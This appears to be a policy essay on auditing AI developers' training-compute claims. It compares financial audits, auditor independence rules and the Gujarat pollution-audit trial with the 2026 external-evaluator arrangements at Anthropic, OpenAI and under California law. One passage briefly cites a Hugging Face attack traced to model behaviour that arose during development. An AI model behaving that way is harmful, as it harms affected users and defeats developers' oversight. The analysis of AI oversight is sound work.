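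For compute, the equivalent would be a developer that announced "below 10^26 FLOP" when its private estimate was 9.85 × 10^25 and its staff thought the true total might be over 10^26. An auditor should object to this statement even if it is true. The Financial Reporting Council lists a poor description of how sensitive an exchange rate is among the disclosure failures that may be material, and not disclosing such a thin margin is the same kind of failure.

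### How far these resemble audit opinions

The October review comes close to a scope limitation, since its only evidence was a report by the company under review. A financial auditor in that position would disclaim an opinion. METR instead gave a best guess and listed its doubts. This is more informative than a disclaimer, but a regulator couldn't enforce a threshold based on a best guess.

The November redactions are different because METR had seen the evidence and only its readers had not. Readers of company accounts never see the auditor's files either. They accept this because the company followed published accounting rules and the auditor followed published auditing standards, so they know what the opinion means without seeing the evidence. METR had no such rules to point to, so the missing evidence is a bigger problem for its readers.

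Cotra (2026) makes a similar point about the whole field in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports her argument. It describes the models as "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", but no outside rule defines "unlikely" or "strong". Her objection applies less to a compute claim, because an auditor can recalculate the number once the counting rules are settled.

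*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) models AI audits on financial ones. It requires fixed public criteria and a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, so that readers can act on it. Under this framework, METR's work would probably count as a risk assessment, which can end in an open list of concerns.

In May, METR (2026) also judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. This resembles an adverse opinion, but an adverse opinion means that the statement is wrong, and a poorly supported conclusion can still be true. METR then issued an updated review that took account of Anthropic's planned changes, and kept the original available. In a financial audit, this exchange would happen privately before publication, and shareholders would see only the corrected accounts.

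METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites and a staff survey on model use. METR did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. A compute auditor would have to review such omissions, because a developer could cite trade secrets to hide the size of its cluster, and then nobody outside could repeat even the simplest capacity check. METR's table of withheld evidence is worth copying. The auditor could leave the number of chips out of the opinion, disclose the omission, and state whether the conclusion depends on that number.

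### What readers infer from a clean opinion

Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public expects of an audit and what auditors do. In 1993 the New Zealand researcher Brenda Porter traced it partly to unreasonable expectations, partly to standards that require too little, and partly to auditors who don't meet the standards. EY's failure to ask the Singapore bank about Wirecard's money is an example of the third, and clearer wording in the audit report would not have helped.

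An unmodified opinion on 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP would predictably create unreasonable expectations. Some readers would take it to mean that the model is safe, though the auditor never looked at what the model can do. Others would assume that the developer has no model above the threshold, but the opinion covers only one model, and the other 152 million chip-hours might include the training of a larger one. The figure would also look exact, even though the auditor would accept an error of up to 3.2 million chip-hours.

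The developer would have good reason to encourage these readings, since a press release has room for the phrase "independently audited" but not for the counting rules. Lam and colleagues, drawing on the accounting scholar Michael Power, warn of a related problem in which an audit merely moves the public's trust from the company to its auditor, who then needs auditing too.

A longer report would narrow the gap a little. Auditors of listed companies already describe the matters that took most of their attention, and British ones also publish their materiality. A compute report could give the materiality limit (3.2 million chip-hours), the upper limit from the sample (1.48 million) and the distance to the threshold (15.4 million). It should also name the counting rules in the sentence that gives the opinion, so that journalists don't miss them.

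### What the auditor must tell the authorities

Auditors owe their clients confidentiality, so they may report wrongdoing to the government only where a law requires or permits it.

In the United States, an auditor who learns of a probable illegal act must tell managers and make sure the board's audit committee knows. If the act materially affects the accounts and the company does not correct the problem in time, the auditor reports to the full board, which has one business day to inform the SEC. If the board does not, the auditor must send the report to the SEC within another business day, even after resigning. EU law is broader for listed companies, banks and insurers. Their auditors must promptly tell the supervisor about material breaches of the laws that govern the business, serious doubts about its survival, and any qualified opinion, adverse opinion or disclaimer of opinion.

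British auditors have to report suspected money laundering to the National Crime Agency, and warning the client can be a crime. The Financial Reporting Council, which requires auditors to tell managers about every misstatement, therefore makes an exception where the law forbids it.

None of these duties was written for compute. If the invented developer hired an auditor voluntarily, received the adverse opinion above and did not disclose it, the regulator would still have only the developer's figure of 8.1 × 10^25 on file. A compute law should require the auditor to send every modified opinion straight to the regulator, and to notify the regulator of any resignation and the reasons for it. It should also let the auditor report a suspected falsified log before telling the developer, because the developer controls the machines that store the remaining evidence.

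## Who pays the auditor and who checks the work

In a statutory audit, the company under examination chooses and pays its auditor. If compute claims were audited the same way, the firm deciding whether the invented developer's model had passed 10^26 FLOP would also want the developer to hire it again the next year.

Companies pay for their own audits because the readers of an audit report can't easily do so. A listed company may have thousands of shareholders and lenders, and each could read the auditor's opinion without helping to pay for it.

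The usual defence of this arrangement is that auditors want to protect their reputations. In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo argued that a large audit firm has more to lose from a scandal than it gains by pleasing one client. The collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, in 2002 exposed a weakness in this argument. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. These fees were small for the firm as a whole but very large for the Houston office and the partners who handled Enron and made the decisions.

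### Rules for auditors and their clients

After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars audit firms from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit. The lead partner must hand over to a colleague after five years. An audit committee of independent directors, instead of the finance chief, appoints the auditor and sets the fee.

EU law goes further and makes listed companies change audit firms, normally after ten years. The evidence for this remedy is weaker. Italy has required these changes since 1975, and Cameran, Francis and colleagues found in 2015 that the quality of companies' reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later. A new auditor doesn't know the company yet, and a compute auditor would have the same difficulty with an unfamiliar job scheduler, so changing the people every few years seems better than changing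 the firm.

The consulting ban transfers well to compute audits. A firm that designed a developer's job labels or sold it monitoring software shouldn't also test whether they work.

Audit committees would help much less with compute audits than with financial audits. Their directors represent shareholders, who lose money when managers inflate profits, so the committee has a reason to want a strict auditor. Shareholders don't lose money when a developer understates its compute, and may gain, because the company avoids legal duties and can release its model sooner. The public, which bears the risk of understated compute, has no seat on the committee.

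Investors who relied on false accounts can sue the auditor for their losses, as Wirecard's investors are trying to do with EY. Hardly anyone could prove a financial loss from a compute figure that was 20% too low, so a compute law would have to set its own penalty for a negligent audit opinion.

### Public inspection of auditors

The PCAOB also inspects audit firms, every year for those with more than 100 listed clients and at least every three years for smaller ones. Listed companies pay most of the fees that fund this work, in proportion to their market value.

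In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB found that 39% of the audits it reviewed lacked sufficient evidence for the auditor's opinion, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. These rates don't describe audits in general, because inspectors mostly pick difficult ones, and a deficient audit doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. Still, the largest firms fall short in a fifth of the audits inspectors choose, even after two decades of inspection, so new compute auditors will probably do worse.

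There is fairly good evidence that inspection improves audits. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their auditors, so Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the board could inspect with those whose auditors it couldn't. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in internal controls. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, but Lamoreaux found no difference in the two groups' reporting before inspections began. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to earnings news after inspections started, which suggests they trusted the figures more.

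Inspection can also reduce auditors' effort. Using confidential PCAOB data, Daniel Aobdia (2018) found that firms put more effort into an audit after inspectors criticised it and less after a clean result.

Audit firms may cheat on inspections too. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to review, and some of its partners then reworked the files for those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An inspector of compute auditors should therefore wait until late to choose which files to review, and should require each auditor to submit a hash of its working papers when it signs its report, as the developer would do with its job log.

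### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on who should pay comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required high-polluting factories to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions and send the results to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as a company does in a statutory audit.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) report the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the regulator on 473 factories over two years and randomly put 233 of them under a new system. It assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent engineers back-checked the auditors by repeating a random sample of their readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more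 if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particulates (soot and dust). Back-checks put the true share at 59%. The false readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, although some of them worked under both systems in the same year. Factories audited under the new system then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters.

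The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Without back-checks, randomly assigned auditors might have been independent but lazy. The trial also depended on a regulator that would act on bad readings, since otherwise the factories would have had no reason to clean up.

A compute regulator could copy most of the design. Developers would pay a levy based on how many chips they control, and the regulator would assign the auditor. An auditor would then lose nothing by being strict. There may be only a few qualified auditors and a few developers near the threshold, so a developer could often guess which auditor it would get, but it couldn't dismiss them.

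Back-checks would be harder for compute than for chimneys, because nobody can rerun last month's chip-hours and the second engineer would have to work from the preserved records. Suppose the first auditor examined 58 of the hypothetical developer's unclaimed chip-hours, and the regulator then picked 12 of them at random to re-examine, which would take about six days. Suppose also that the unclaimed chip-hours included 15.4 million hidden ones and the first auditor had accepted every false description. The probability that the 12 included at least one false description would then be 1 − 0.899^12, or 72%, though the second engineer would still have to recognise it.

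### The arrangements for AI developers in 2026

AI developers are now inviting outsiders in, mostly on terms the developers set.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses | Who may publish | Who inspects the auditor | Compute figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Left to the companies | The developer | Left to the companies | Nobody | Not in the dated commitments |
| California's SB 813 | The developer may, at market rates | The developer, from a state list | The verifier reports on its methods and funding, not on each client | A state agency can withdraw its status | Possible, but not named |
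| METR at Anthropic | METR traditionally takes no company fees; Anthropic supplies equipment and space | Anthropic | METR, subject to redactions | Nobody | METR can see them but gives no opinion on a total |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Accenture, with narrower rights than METR | Nobody | Not in the announced work |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Unclear, apart from METR's usual policy | OpenAI | The assessors, subject to redactions and delays | Nobody | Not in the announced work |

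In December the six signatories of the September 29 accord, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also set a January 31 target for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring a friendly firm for a narrow job. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the criticism is right.

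Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to write the rules for designating "independent verification organizations". Developers may pay their verifiers as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. That prevents the most direct kind of bribery, but auditors of the Gujarat factories reported false readings without a success fee because they wanted the next contract.

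SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier. One reason to hire one is that if someone sues over harm from the model, an audit under the state's standards counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. This could lead developers to choose lenient verifiers. The law defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Controls over counting compute arguably qualify, since the duties California imposes depend on the count.

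Starting January 1, 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will require anyone selling covered AI audits in California to register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking a job with the client for 12 months afterwards. The legislature should have kept that rule, because a promised job can influence an auditor as much as a fee. The agency can investigate alleged violations and remove an auditor from the register. This is weaker than routine inspection, because outsiders would seldom know enough about a compute audit to complain about a poor one.

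METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of the company arrangements. Six METR staff have employee-like access, and Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require redactions, as it did in November. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute among the information too commercially sensitive to publish, and gives this as a reason to let evaluators see it instead. METR could therefore probably check a compute claim if Anthropic agreed to include it in the work.

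METR's independence is disputed. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. But METR has published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, and it depends less on any one company for money, having raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Gyges is still right that METR's authority is revocable, since Anthropic could end its access in a way that a bank can't with its examiners.

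Accepting free tools from a developer also makes an auditor dependent on it, though to a lesser degree. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of credits provided by OpenAI. The model METR ran came from the same family as the attackers. A compute auditor who sorted job records with the developer's own model would be in a similar position, and should check a sample by hand or with a competitor's model.

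Accenture's conflict is more obvious. Anthropic pays it directly to attack new models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. American independence rules let an auditor buy a client's product as an ordinary customer but forbid closer business relationships. Since late 2025 the two companies have had a joint business group to sell services built on Claude, which an accounting firm could not have with an audit client. Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. Anthropic could start a pool by paying its fees to a body that chose the evaluators and inviting its competitors to join.

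OpenAI's assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which the White House accord lacks. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) finds access in the pilot much more restricted than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees, but accepts that the pilot plausibly meets the accord.

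The pilots are also short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, less than half of the invented developer's 90-day period. Apollo has six people there for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work.

### Accounting firms or technical evaluators

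Accounting firms already know how to send confirmations, draw samples, document their reasoning and withhold a clean opinion. They can lose their licences, they carry insurance to pay claims, and inspectors read their files. AB 1405 therefore exempts licensed accountants, under certain conditions, from some of its reporting and independence rules and leaves complaints about them to the state's accountancy board.

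Financial auditors aren't trained to tell whether a job labelled "evaluation" was really training. The large audit firms also have commercial interests beyond the audit fee. They sell AI consulting, use the developers' models and would welcome a new kind of compulsory audit, so their claim that AI needs "assurance" is partly a sales pitch.

Technical evaluators can read the code and follow a saved model from one job to the next. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also makes a strong case for having them present during development. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier. For compute, early access would let an auditor collect daily hashes and power readings that nobody can recreate later.

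These organisations also have commercial interests. Apollo offers a monitoring product called Watcher, and a rule requiring embedded evaluators would bring it more work. They are small, few have issued a formal opinion, and no public body inspects them. Their security matters too, because a compute auditor would hold details of a developer's cluster that competitors and foreign governments want. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public AI models, though it believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

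An accounting firm should probably lead the audit of a compute claim, because most of the procedures come from accounting, and hire engineers from an evaluator to examine the sampled jobs. The accountants would sign the opinion and carry the liability. The engineers would need the right to publish a disagreement, because otherwise the lead firm could overrule the only people who understood the evidence. Neither group should have sold anything to the developer in the previous two or three years. This rule would exclude some of the best-qualified candidates at first, so a regulator might have to accept a few disclosed conflicts of interest in early audits and compensate by spending more on back-checks.
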